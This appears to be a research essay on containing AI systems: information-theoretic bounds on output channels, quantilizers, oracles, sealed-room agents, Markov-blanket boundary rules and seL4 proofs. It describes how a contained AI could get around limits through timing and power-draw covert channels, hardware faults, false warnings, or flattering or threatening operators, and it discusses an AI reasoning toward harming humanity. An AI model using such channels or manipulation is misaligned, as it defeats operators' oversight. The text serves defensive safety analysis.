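Counting bits does give a bound on harm if we know how dangerous a randomly chosen message would be. Suppose the system sends one of N = 2ᴮ messages, and let c(m) be the chance of a catastrophe if the operators receive message m. If a random-number generator picked the message, with every message equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe would be the average

p = (1/N) Σ c(m).

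The most dangerous message cannot have a larger c(m) than all the messages added together, and their sum is Np. So however the system chooses,

P(catastrophe) ≤ 2ᴮ × p.

If p is 10⁻¹², a system that sends 20 bits has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. For 40 bits the bound is 1.1, which gives no guarantee because no probability exceeds 1. The bound holds whatever the system's goals or intelligence, and for a given number of bits it depends only on p.

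A similar bound applies when a message is dangerous only because of something the system knows. Suppose a 40-bit code opens a valve at a chemical plant. A random guess has about a 10⁻¹² chance of being right. A system that knows the code can reveal all of it in 40 bits. If it can send only 20 bits, it can reveal half the code, and an accomplice who guesses the rest has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the valve.

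Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, proved a general result that covers this case:

P(bad event) ≤ 2^(maximal leakage) × β.

Here β is the greatest chance of the bad event when the message does not depend on the secret. The same number therefore limits both how well an observer can guess a secret and how much a system can raise the chance of harm by using what it knows.

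### The bound in statistics

In statistics, β can come from a theorem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies analysts who repeatedly test models on the same held-out data. Each result reveals a little about the data, so the analysts may choose a model that fits the quirks of that data and does badly on new data. If the earlier results fit into k bits, the chance of a misleading test is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with fresh data.

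Suppose the held-out set has 10,000 examples, and a test is misleading if it misjudges a model's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. For a model chosen in advance, a standard theorem bounds the chance of a misleading test below 4 × 10⁻²². After 30 yes-or-no answers about the data, the bound is still only about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The bound stops being useful after about 71 answers.

Dwork and colleagues use this in designing their tests. One of their methods, Thresholdout, normally reports only that a model has passed, which takes a single bit. It gives more detail only if the model has started to fit the quirks of its training data.

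Limiting the average amount of information is not enough. If the mutual information is k bits and the base chance of a bad event is δ, the event can still have a probability as high as k/(2 log₂(1/δ)). With k = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², that is about 1 in 80. In the valve example, a system that sends the full 40-bit code once every 80 days and is otherwise silent averages less than one bit a day. A cap on the average would allow this, so the operators need a cap on every message.

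Bits also add up over time. A system that sends 20 bits today and 20 tomorrow can choose among 2⁴⁰ pairs of messages. Esposito and colleagues prove that leakages add up even if each message depends on the earlier ones. A system that sends one bit a day reaches a 40-bit limit in 40 days, so a guarantee for the system's lifetime requires a cap on the total number of bits it ever sends.

Silence counts as a message, so a system that can say yes, say no or stay silent has three options. If it can also choose in which of 1,024 seconds to answer, the timing carries 10 more bits. The operators can remove that choice by delivering every answer at a fixed time.

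### Are random messages safe?

No comparable theorem gives the probability p that a random message causes a catastrophe. Testing could not establish p either, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 10⁻¹² would take about 3 trillion random messages without a catastrophe.

The number p also depends on what the messages mean to the people who read them. If the question is "Should we open the sluice gate?" and the operators do whatever the answer says, a random one-bit answer opens the gate half the time. Any estimate of p also has to assume that the operators believe the AI chose the message, because they would probably ignore a message they knew was random.

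For long messages, p may be tiny just because almost every random string of 1,250 characters is gibberish, which nobody acts on. But a capable AI would send readable text, and the harmlessness of gibberish is not evidence that readable text is harmless.

Even when p is known, the bound may add little. If p is 10⁻¹² for a 20-bit channel, the chances c(m) for all the messages add up to about one in a million, so anyone who claims to know p is already claiming that no message on the list has a chance higher than that total. The bound is more informative when people can estimate the risk of each message separately, for example from the number of mistakes inspectors have made.

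### Quantilizers

Another approach is to replace random strings with actions that people take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea to design an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, which is a system that is assigned to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

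A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that human traders take and how often they take them. It ranks those actions by expected performance, then picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1.

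Suppose chemists have proposed 1,000 enzymes, and one of them is a toxin that scores well on every test. A random choice picks it 0.1 per cent of the time. A system that always takes the highest score may pick it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the top ten, so it picks the toxin at most 10 per cent of the time.

A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᴮ has the same bound as a system that sends B bits, and the two are about equally powerful. Suppose somebody draws a million plans at random from the base distribution and numbers them. A 20-bit message can identify the best plan on the list, which will typically be about as good as a plan from the top millionth of the distribution. But a counter outside the system can enforce a limit on bits, whereas a quantilizer is safe only if the AI chooses at random as the design requires.

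The base distribution also has to be safe. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this of human behaviour: designers may forget to penalise some failures, but they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they forget should be rare in the base distribution. Even so, with q = 0.001, a failure that happens once in a million human actions could happen once in a thousand. If the quantilizer makes a separate choice at every step, these increases multiply. Over ten choices with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become 10 billion times as likely.

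*Explained simply quantilizers* discusses Taylor's optimality theorem. If designers know a safe base distribution but know nothing about the harm that actions cause except that it is never negative, they may as well use something like a quantilizer. Developers already do something similar when they train language models with human feedback and penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. That penalty usually limits an average difference, so, like a limit on mutual information, it can allow rare but serious exceptions.

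### From one bit to a page of text

The bound becomes useless well before a message is as long as a paragraph. The table shows how small p must be to guarantee that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million. It assumes 8 bits for each character of ordinary text and 2 bits for each letter of a genome, since each is one of four possible letters.

| Message | Bits | Number of possible messages | p needed for a one-in-a-million guarantee |
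|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Random eight-character password | About 53 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻²² |
| Paragraph of 100 words | 4,800 | 10¹⁴⁴⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴⁵¹ |
| Small viral genome of 5,000 letters | 10,000 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰¹⁶ |
| Page of 500 words | 24,000 | 10⁷²²⁵ | 10⁻⁷²³¹ |

English is repetitive, so a good program might compress the paragraph to 600 bits, but p would still have to be about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. The chance of a mistake in any argument that p is this small is far greater than 10⁻¹⁸⁷.

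Most paragraphs are harmless, but that depends on their content, which the bound doesn't take into account. A password that lets an attacker into a power station can be hundreds of times shorter than a harmless page of poetry. The number of bits needed to send a day's enzyme designs out of the laboratory could also carry the whole genome of a small virus.

### Oracles that choose from a short list

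An oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the worst-case assumption that the oracle wants to escape and will send any message that leads people to release it. They propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose its answer from a list that contains no such message, so it can earn a reward only by giving a good answer.

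In the enzyme laboratory, biologists could draw up a list of 32 enzymes that they consider safe and ask which one works best in hot water. The answer takes 5 bits. The bench then tests all 32 and ranks them, and an oracle that names the enzyme ranked r receives

reward = (32 − r)/31.

The best enzyme scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this kind of formula for an oracle that predicts which company's shares will do best.

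The safety result follows from the assumption that every answer on the list is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but they don't say how to estimate it. If people check the list instead, the 2ᴮ bound shows why the list should be short. Suppose the biologists have a one-in-ten-million chance of wrongly approving any given enzyme, and the oracle knows about every mistake. With 32 enzymes, the chance that the list contains a mistake the oracle can exploit is at most about 3 in a million. With a million enzymes, it could be as high as 10 per cent.

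Some questions are unsuitable even with a short list. If investors follow the oracle's advice, naming a company can raise its share price and make the oracle's prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The enzyme question qualifies because predicting how well an enzyme will work doesn't change how well it works.

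An oracle's answer can be harder to judge when the alternatives are never tried. If the oracle recommends a research project, for example, the project's success doesn't show whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out.

Some questions need longer answers than people are sure are safe. Suppose people are sure only about messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. Two oracles could supply 5 bits each, but the two halves might combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, and if each oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. These conditions remove the oracles' motive to cooperate, but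 the messages still add up to 10 bits, so the 2ᴮ bound is no stronger than for a single 10-bit message.

A few bits can still be very useful. Twenty bits can identify the faulty line in a program of a million lines, or pick the best of a million candidate materials. One bit can settle a mathematical question if the AI writes a long proof inside the sealed site, a trusted checker examines it there, and only the verdict leaves. But 20 bits can't describe a new enzyme that isn't already on a list.

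Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers because it relies on incentives instead of a limit on bits. Occasionally, and at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If people see the answer, the oracle gets no reward. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

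In a test with 26 fictional companies, an oracle of this kind learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its answers stayed hidden. It still made errors when people saw the answers, because the predictions changed the profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the oracle publicly predicted 6. The design also needs an automatic judge that the oracle can't manipulate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to hide any in reality.

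### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe a more elaborate arrangement in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator gives it rewards, and it tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room.

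The agent can affect the outside world only after the door opens, and by then it can earn no more reward for that episode, so power outside the room is useless to it. By contrast, AIXI, a theoretical model of an extremely intelligent agent, would eventually seek power in the world to control its own reward.

While the agent is still learning how its rewards work, it might wrongly believe that events outside the room affect its score, which would give it a reason to plan for them. The formal result is that, with a probability the designers can choose in advance, the agent eventually does not seek outside power. For the earlier period, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only an informal argument that the agent should quickly learn that its rewards stop when the door opens early. The algorithm also requires far too much computing to run, so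 the design is a starting point for practical systems that nobody has built yet.

The room does not limit how much the agent can tell the operator. An operator who reads for an hour can take in about 15,000 words, or roughly 700,000 bits, and remember some of them after leaving. The 2ᴮ bound is uninformative for a conversation of that length, so safety depends on the agent having no motive to influence the outside world.

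An agent without that motive can still do harm. Its reward depends on how good its work looks before the door opens, so it might propose an enzyme that passes every test in the room but causes illness ten years later. It could also raise its reward by flattering or threatening the operator, who is in the room with it. The arrangement therefore suits work that the operator can check completely before leaving, such as a mathematical proof, better than it suits enzyme design.

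## Can physical boundaries around people stand in for the concept of harm?

Caps on weight, energy and bits treat a tube of toxin and a tube of detergent enzyme alike. The toxin is worse because of what it does inside a person's body. Some researchers therefore propose a position between purely physical limits and a ban on harm. An AI's world model would locate people by the boundaries that separate them from their surroundings, and the safety specification would forbid the AI from causing anything to cross those boundaries. If "inside" and "outside" have physical definitions, the specification could distinguish the two tubes without using the word "harm".

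### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The proposal relies on a conjecture in Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early version of the plan behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can write an understandable list of things that must not happen, that avoiding everything on the list would make an existential catastrophe unlikely, and that avoiding all of it is possible. Dalrymple states this in terms of features, which are numbers calculated from a course of events in the world model:

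- People can understand the features, so they can check that each one measures what they intended.
- Each feature covers a finite course of events, such as the next ten years, so nobody has to predict the whole future.
- A feature is zero if there is no violation and negative if there is one. It can never be positive.
- If all the features are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. This is weaker than a proof of safety, and it does not promise anyone a good life.
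- Bringing all the features to zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

Kolly and Segerie (2023), in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, illustrate the idea with loud music. People can protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if they understand nothing about music. We could write this as

feature = min(0, 80 − loudest level in decibels).

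A concert that peaks at 75 decibels scores 0, and one that peaks at 95 scores −15. Silence also scores 0, so an AI gains nothing by turning the music down below 75 decibels.

The last condition matters because if the list were impossible to satisfy, people would have to make the judgements it was meant to avoid. Suppose the list also requires the AI to keep people from burning, and the only fire alarm that will wake them reaches 95 decibels. The AI can't bring both features to zero, so somebody has to decide how much hearing damage to accept to prevent a burn. If zero were unreachable, the AI would also have a reason to keep reducing a small violation by ever more drastic means.

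Dalrymple expects to find a suitable property between "don't kill everyone" and the full set of principles that people would endorse on reflection. According to Kolly and Segerie, he is optimistic about a list that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial list for decades could be risky.

### Markov blankets

Dalrymple's main candidate for the features is a set of boundaries defined by Markov blankets, which come from statistics. Suppose a heater switches on whenever a thermometer reads below 18 degrees. Cold weather makes it more likely that the heater is on, so the weather helps us predict the heater. But if we already know the thermometer reading, the weather tells us nothing more:

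P(heater on | reading, weather) = P(heater on | reading).

The heater and the weather are then conditionally independent given the reading. A Markov blanket for a group of variables is a set of other variables that separates the group from the rest, as the thermometer separates the heater from the weather. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* defines this separation as the group being independent of all other variables given the blanket.

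Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, uses this idea to define the boundary of a living system. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- A, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mostly control.
- P, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mostly controls.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

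In a cell, V includes the DNA, P includes the receptors that respond to chemicals outside, and A includes the pumps that push substances out. In a person, P includes the eyes and ears, and A includes the muscles. Critch calls the boundary a directed Markov blanket because influence comes in through P and goes out through A. He also requires the viscera and boundary to make decisions that keep the system going, which excludes a sealed jar.

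### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks in bits of mutual information. Let V′, A′, P′ and E′ be the four parts at the next moment. At each step,

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is how much information the environment gives about the system's next internal state (its viscera) and actions if we already know its current viscera and boundary. Exfiltration is how much information the viscera give about what happens next outside the system if we already know the current boundary and environment.

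Suppose a woman sits in a room where a lamp switches on or off at random every second. The light affects her thoughts, but only through her eyes. If we know the present state of her eyes and brain, also knowing whether the lamp is on doesn't improve our prediction of her next thought, so infiltration is zero.

Now suppose somebody attaches an electrode to her arm, and a machine tosses a fair coin every second. Her arm jerks on heads and stays still on tails. Nothing in her brain or senses predicts the toss, but the toss determines what her arm does next, so infiltration is 1 bit a second.

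Exfiltration works the same way for information flowing out. If she makes a random yes-or-no choice and announces it, the information leaves through her voice, which is part of A, so exfiltration is zero. If a scanner reads the choice from her brain before she speaks, exfiltration is 1 bit. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* links exfiltration to privacy.

Critch leaves open how to combine the steps, for instance by averaging them or taking the maximum. If the electrode works for one second a day, the average is about 0.00001 bits a second, while the maximum is 1 bit. A stabbing also lasts only a few seconds, so a limit on the average could miss it.

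The number of bits is a poor guide to how badly someone is hurt. If the coin lands heads every time, the toss carries no information, so infiltration is zero even though her arm now jerks every second. A test based on cause and effect would avoid this mistake, because changing the toss would still change what her arm does.

Measured infiltration also depends on how the variables are chosen. Suppose P includes every particle in the thin layer of space that the skin occupies. A bullet is then part of P while it passes through that layer. If the time steps are short enough, the bullet reaches the organs through P, just as light reaches the brain through the eyes, and infiltration stays at zero. Defining P as working skin and sense organs would keep the bullet in E, but that definition requires someone to recognise working skin.

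Critch's requirement about decisions helps here, because a fatal bullet ends the decision-making process. He describes that process with a decision rule, which predicts the system's next internal state and actions from V, A and P. The rule also allows for harmless crossings. For example, two paramecia may open their membranes to exchange DNA, and if each does so according to its own decision rule, neither has violated the other's boundary.

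### Violence, pandemics and cancer

Kolly and Segerie say that a rule against crossing people's boundaries would cover deaths from violence and pandemics, since blades, bullets and viruses come from outside. It would probably not cover deaths from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary. An AI would have to cross the boundary itself to remove the tumour.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple (known online as davidad) says he wants boundaries to formalise rules against doing harm and disrespecting people's autonomy. His most ambitious aim is a rule against excluding people from cooperation. He agrees that boundaries would not be enough for safety, and that a specification would probably need separate requirements for things such as clean air and water.

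Dalrymple also gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that protected every boundary would stop the surgeon. He hopes for "boundary protocols" that would let people permit such crossings, but says he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. He credits the broader idea to Critch.

Unlike the physical caps, a boundary rule in the enzyme laboratory would forbid delivery of the toxin if the world model predicted that people would swallow it. The rule could also forbid opening the sluice gate, because the water would fill people's lungs. But the world model would have to trace the toxin from the hatch to somebody's stomach, which is much harder than weighing the tube.

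The rule would also need a threshold. Substances cross people's skin and lungs all the time, and a reader of the discussion with Dalrymple asks whether exhaled carbon dioxide or a little alcohol would count as a violation. Setting the threshold by dose requires knowing what each substance does to the body.

Bacteria have boundaries too, so protecting every living system would forbid antibiotics. Dalrymple mainly means the boundaries of humans and, to some degree, of animals and plants. He intends to involve people in building the world model that identifies these boundaries. So even with a physical definition of a boundary, people still choose which boundaries matter.

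### Finding a boundary that moves

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't pick out an agent that moves. Suppose the variables of a world model describe small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper may hop left or right. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables, chosen without knowing their values. A blanket around only the left-hand path misses the grasshopper whenever it hops right, while a blanket around both paths always includes places where the grasshopper isn't. A model with a single variable for the grasshopper would avoid the problem, but building that model requires already having identified the grasshopper.

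The researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket needn't consist of the model's original variables. It could be "the temperature of the skin's surface", wherever the skin happens to be. Demski accepted that the original argument had made an unnecessary assumption. But he pointed out that variables defined this way may not fit neatly into a causal diagram, and Critch needs causes to separate what comes in from what goes out. We also can't locate the skin just by knowing that its temperature belongs to a blanket. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski nevertheless sees no fundamental reason why some other mathematical definition of a boundary violation couldn't exist.

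*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms. A definition that tracks a pattern rather than particular molecules might avoid this objection, but it would have to recognise the same person even as their molecules are replaced over the years.

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find agents in unlabeled data. He simulated several simple controllers in a shared environment and recorded their variables. An algorithm grouped variables that shared information, then tested whether each group had a Markov blanket, allowing a small information leak. If the test failed, the algorithm regrouped the variables into fewer groups and tested again.

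When the simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the algorithm quickly merged them into one. It also merges agents that behave identically, such as separate solar panels that respond to the same sunlight. If the algorithm merged two people who were talking, a blow from one to the other would be inside a single boundary, and the rule would miss it, as it misses a tumour.

Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. It needs many samples and detailed measurements of what happens inside each agent, which nobody has for humans. It can also draw the wrong boundaries if the data leave out a common cause of several variables.

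Other recent work is more theoretical. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no boundary with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space. The number measures how well a local blanket separates inside from outside. This suits organisms with leaky boundaries better, but a prohibition would still need a cut-off. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, argues that in systems under selection pressure, blankets form at the scale where causal power is greatest. If so, this could help a program choose whether to treat a cell, a person or a company as the agent.

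A different approach is to look for agents by experiment. DeepMind (2022) proposed a causal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. This definition doesn't require a Markov blanket, but it would identify many kinds of agents, and somebody would still have to decide which ones to protect.

There is also little practical evidence about the wider plan. Two years after he and Kolly wrote their post, Segerie knew of no public prototype, even in a simple video game. He called this his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

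### Speech crosses the boundary too

Suppose an operator at the enzyme laboratory reads "The hatch seal is leaking" on the text line. The message is a useful warning if it is true, but it may be a trick to get the hatch open if it is false. In both cases, the same text reaches the operator's brain through the eyes.

Critch's infiltration is zero for both messages because they arrive through the passive boundary. A stricter rule could count all information that passes from the senses to the brain, for example I(V′; P | V). That rule would count both messages, and the AI could not warn anyone. A rule based on information flow therefore allows both honest speech and manipulation or forbids both, because they differ in whether the message is true and why the AI sent it.

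Critch's decision rule partly answers this objection. A message that stopped the operator from making decisions in her usual way would be a violation, even if it came in through her eyes. But the rule doesn't cover the false warning, which works because she decides as she always does, by taking reports of leaks seriously. And a good teacher may permanently change how a student makes decisions, but few people would call that a violation.

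A commenter on Demski's post offers another reply, which is to map which people are under the rhetorical influence of which agents. If one computer were influencing a rapidly growing group of people, investigators would have a reason to look closer. The map could reveal large-scale influence, but an honest and popular adviser would also gather a following.

### When somebody's values have been subverted

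A person can keep every legal right and still lose control of their life. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Wei Dai imagines building an impregnable fortress around himself. An AI then gives him an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument, and he abandons his own goals for the AI's. The walls are intact and he still owns everything inside them. Dai asks whether his property rights are secure, and how anyone could define "subverted" without referring to a person's goals.

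Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, raised the example again in 2024, in a discussion of Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro's post on provably safe AI. Omohundro agreed that important philosophical questions remained. He proposed starting with infrastructure that provably resists known kinds of attack, and letting people settle the harder questions later through formally specified methods such as voting. Dai replied that this less ambitious goal might be more feasible but didn't address his concern. If an AI had already changed what the voters wanted, a correctly counted vote would reflect that change.

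Limits on exfiltration might help, because it is harder to design an argument for someone whose mind you can't read. In the 2024 discussion with Dalrymple, his questioner suggests that the idea of a boundary stops working if an AI can simulate somebody's brain from a detailed scan. Forbidding such scans would protect that part of the boundary. But people also reveal a great deal by talking, and Critch's measure doesn't count anything that leaves through the active boundary. The AI in the fortress example might learn enough from a few years of conversation to design its argument.

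### Could obeying prohibitions lead to catastrophe?

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that an AI can follow a respectable moral theory and still threaten humanity. He considers a common form of deontology in which the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them by a similar amount.

Having a child causes somebody to experience both pains and pleasures. Under this theory, causing the pains is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater. If the benefits of a typical life are only modestly greater, having children is wrong.

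An AI that accepted this argument might refuse to help anyone have children. But some deontologists hold that we should break a rule now if this is the only way to avoid breaking it many more times later. If the AI held this view and expected people to make it create 10²³ new minds, it might choose to kill or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today. Even if it could not do anything impermissible, it might judge that sterilising everyone by nonlethal means was permissible.

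A boundary rule imposes no duty to prevent future births, and it forbids killing or surgically sterilising people because either would cross their boundaries. The objection therefore applies more directly to an AI that follows a complete moral theory than to one that has to obey a short list of prohibitions.

D'Alessandro also considers adding absolute prohibitions to a moral theory, and finds that a list of them isn't enough. Almost any action has some chance of causing serious harm, so forbidding all such actions would stop the AI from acting at all. Forbidding only those whose chance of harm exceeds a threshold, such as one in a million, lets the AI act, but the threshold is arbitrary. It also doesn't tell the AI what to do when every option is forbidden. If the AI has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, it must be able to tell that extinction is worse.

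A specification Dalrymple suggested in 2022 would give an AI no reason to save anyone else once one death was unavoidable. He described a "night watchman" AI that would protect its citizens' boundaries and their basic access to natural resources. Its score would be that of whichever citizen fared worst. If each death scores −1, the AI's score is −1 whether one person dies or eight billion do.

Adding up the scores would treat one death as better than eight billion. But it would also permit the AI to kill one person to save two, which a strict prohibition is supposed to rule out. Neither method causes a problem if every feature can reach zero. If they can't all reach zero, somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's boundary against another's.

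## Can these limits be proved and enforced on real machines?

Every limit needs something to enforce it. In the enzyme laboratory, a computer has to count the bits that leave on the text line, block any beyond 10,000 a day, and keep the AI's programs from using the line in any other way. Researchers have proved that real software can do part of this job. They disagree about whether anyone can prove comparable things about hardware, robots or locks.

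### The seL4 proof

The strongest proof of an information-flow limit in a working system is for seL4, a microkernel. The kernel of an operating system controls the computer's memory and decides which program runs when. A microkernel does little else, so it is small enough to verify. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved that this kernel can stop programs in separate compartments, called partitions, from learning one another's data. Their proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that make up seL4, whereas most earlier proofs of this kind covered hand-written models of a kernel.

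The property proved for seL4 is a form of noninterference, the rule that nothing an observer can see depends on secret information. Strict noninterference would be too strong for the laboratory, because the AI's reports should affect what the operators see, but the seL4 version allows any flow that a written policy permits. Suppose the AI's programs are in one partition, a bit counter is in a second, and the software that drives the text line is in a third. The policy can let data pass from the AI to the counter and from the counter to the line, but not directly from the AI to the line, so the AI can reach the operators only through the counter. The kernel's proof doesn't show that the counter counts correctly, so the operators would need a separate proof of that.

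Murray and colleagues built on two earlier proofs. The first, from 2009, compares the C code with an abstract specification, which is a much simpler mathematical description of what the kernel should do. It shows that

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.

That proof took about 25 person-years. The second proof, from 2011, shows that a program can change only what its permissions cover. These two proofs let Murray and colleagues prove noninterference for the simple specification and carry the result over to the code. They estimate that this cut the effort about tenfold.

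The result carries over to the code only if the specification leaves open no choice whose outcome a program can see. If the specification says only that the kernel returns 0 or 1, code that returns a secret bit satisfies it and leaks the secret. Murray and colleagues had to remove every such choice from the specification, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

The theorem holds even if all the programs are malicious, cooperate with one another, know the kernel's code and run any instructions. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't help an attacker who stays within the theorem's assumptions, and a limit on a capable AI needs this property.

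Work on the proof also exposed possible leaks. seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to it is given up, so a program that gave up its own permission could find out whether a program in another partition still held one. Nobody had explicitly considered this, although some of the team had worked on seL4 for years. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every shared permission where no program can reach it, so that programs never give up the last one.

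### What the proof takes for granted

Since 2013 engineers have proved some of the original assumptions and extended the theorem to newer processors. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, reports that the compiled program matches the C code on two processor families. In 2026 the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 News*). Barry (2026), of Proofcraft, explains that this required new proof techniques because some data now sit in physical registers whose contents may persist when the processor switches programs.

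Other assumptions remain, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption in 2013 | Present state |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Proved for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors |
| About 450 lines of assembly code, the processor's own low-level language, are correct | Still an assumption, for about 340 lines on Arm |
| The start-up code is correct | Still an assumption, for about 1,200 lines |
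| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Still an assumption |
| No device reads or writes memory without going through the processor | Still an assumption, unless somebody verifies the software that controls the device |

The last row matters a great deal for AI because graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in an AI data centre, routinely read and write memory directly. Murray and colleagues hoped that new hardware for controlling such devices would one day relax the restriction, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still lists it among the features that no verified configuration takes into account. The 2013 proof also assumes a computer with a single processor. For now, seL4 is much better suited to the small computer that guards the laboratory's text line than to the data centre behind it.

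The same assumptions restrict what the guard can do. Device interrupts, which hardware uses to signal the processor, must be off, so the guard's software has to keep checking whether a message has arrived. The links between partitions must also stay fixed after start-up, because removing one would send information in both directions. A guard that only counts and forwards text could work under both restrictions.

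### Paths that the model lacks

The confidentiality proof assumes that its model of the hardware includes every relevant information channel. The seL4 Foundation says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

Timing is the main omission. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. One program's use of the cache changes how quickly another program's requests finish, so the second can learn something about the first without reading any forbidden memory. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, points out that ordinary memory protection doesn't prevent this. The kernel can also take slightly longer than planned to switch partitions, which gives programs another way to signal.

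Murray and colleagues thought that timing channels on ordinary modern hardware could at best be made slower. Later researchers have tried to do more. In 2019 Ge and colleagues added "time protection" to an experimental version of seL4, so that the kernel carries out extra protective operations when it switches between programs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out to extend the existing information-flow proofs to cover time protection.

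The seL4 proof effort is unfinished. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) says it relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which states precisely how the processor must behave for the kernel. Proving that a chip meets such a contract would be a further task. In September 2026, Sison still listed verifying the newest mechanisms, which are meant to make one-way communication truly one-way, among the next steps.

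Hardware can also break a rule that the model treats as certain. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly accessing one row of cells in a common type of memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, because the cells are packed so closely that they disturb one another. On a chip with this fault, known as Rowhammer, a program can sometimes change memory that it has no permission to write, which is impossible in seL4's model.

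Murray and colleagues foresaw a simpler case, in which seL4 is moved to a processor with extra registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. If the kernel never read these registers and didn't clear them when switching between partitions, information could leak while the proof remained valid. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a similar fault, which let one program affect another's register value. A separate fault could crash the whole system. Both faults had reached verified configurations because they were in parts of the kernel that the proofs assume to be correct.

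These repairs are evidence both for and against the method. Neither fault contradicted anything the proofs had established, and the seL4 Foundation's next release fixed further problems outside the proofs, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported. Reviewers can use the written list of assumptions to decide where to look, but an attacker can read the same list and needs only one of the assumptions to be false.

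Information can also leave the enzyme laboratory by paths that no kernel controls. For example, the laboratory's electricity supplier can see how much power the site draws. If the AI can vary its workload enough to send one bit a minute through the supplier's meter, it has a channel of 1,440 bits a day in addition to the 10,000 that the operators count. The operators could close this channel by keeping the power draw constant, which would waste electricity, but they would first have to realize that the channel exists.

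### The dispute over proofs about physical things

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover drones, DNA synthesisers and hardware that detects tampering, as well as software. Andrew Dickson argued against this hope in 2024, saying that proofs concern symbols and that no engineered object comes with a proof about what it will do in the world.

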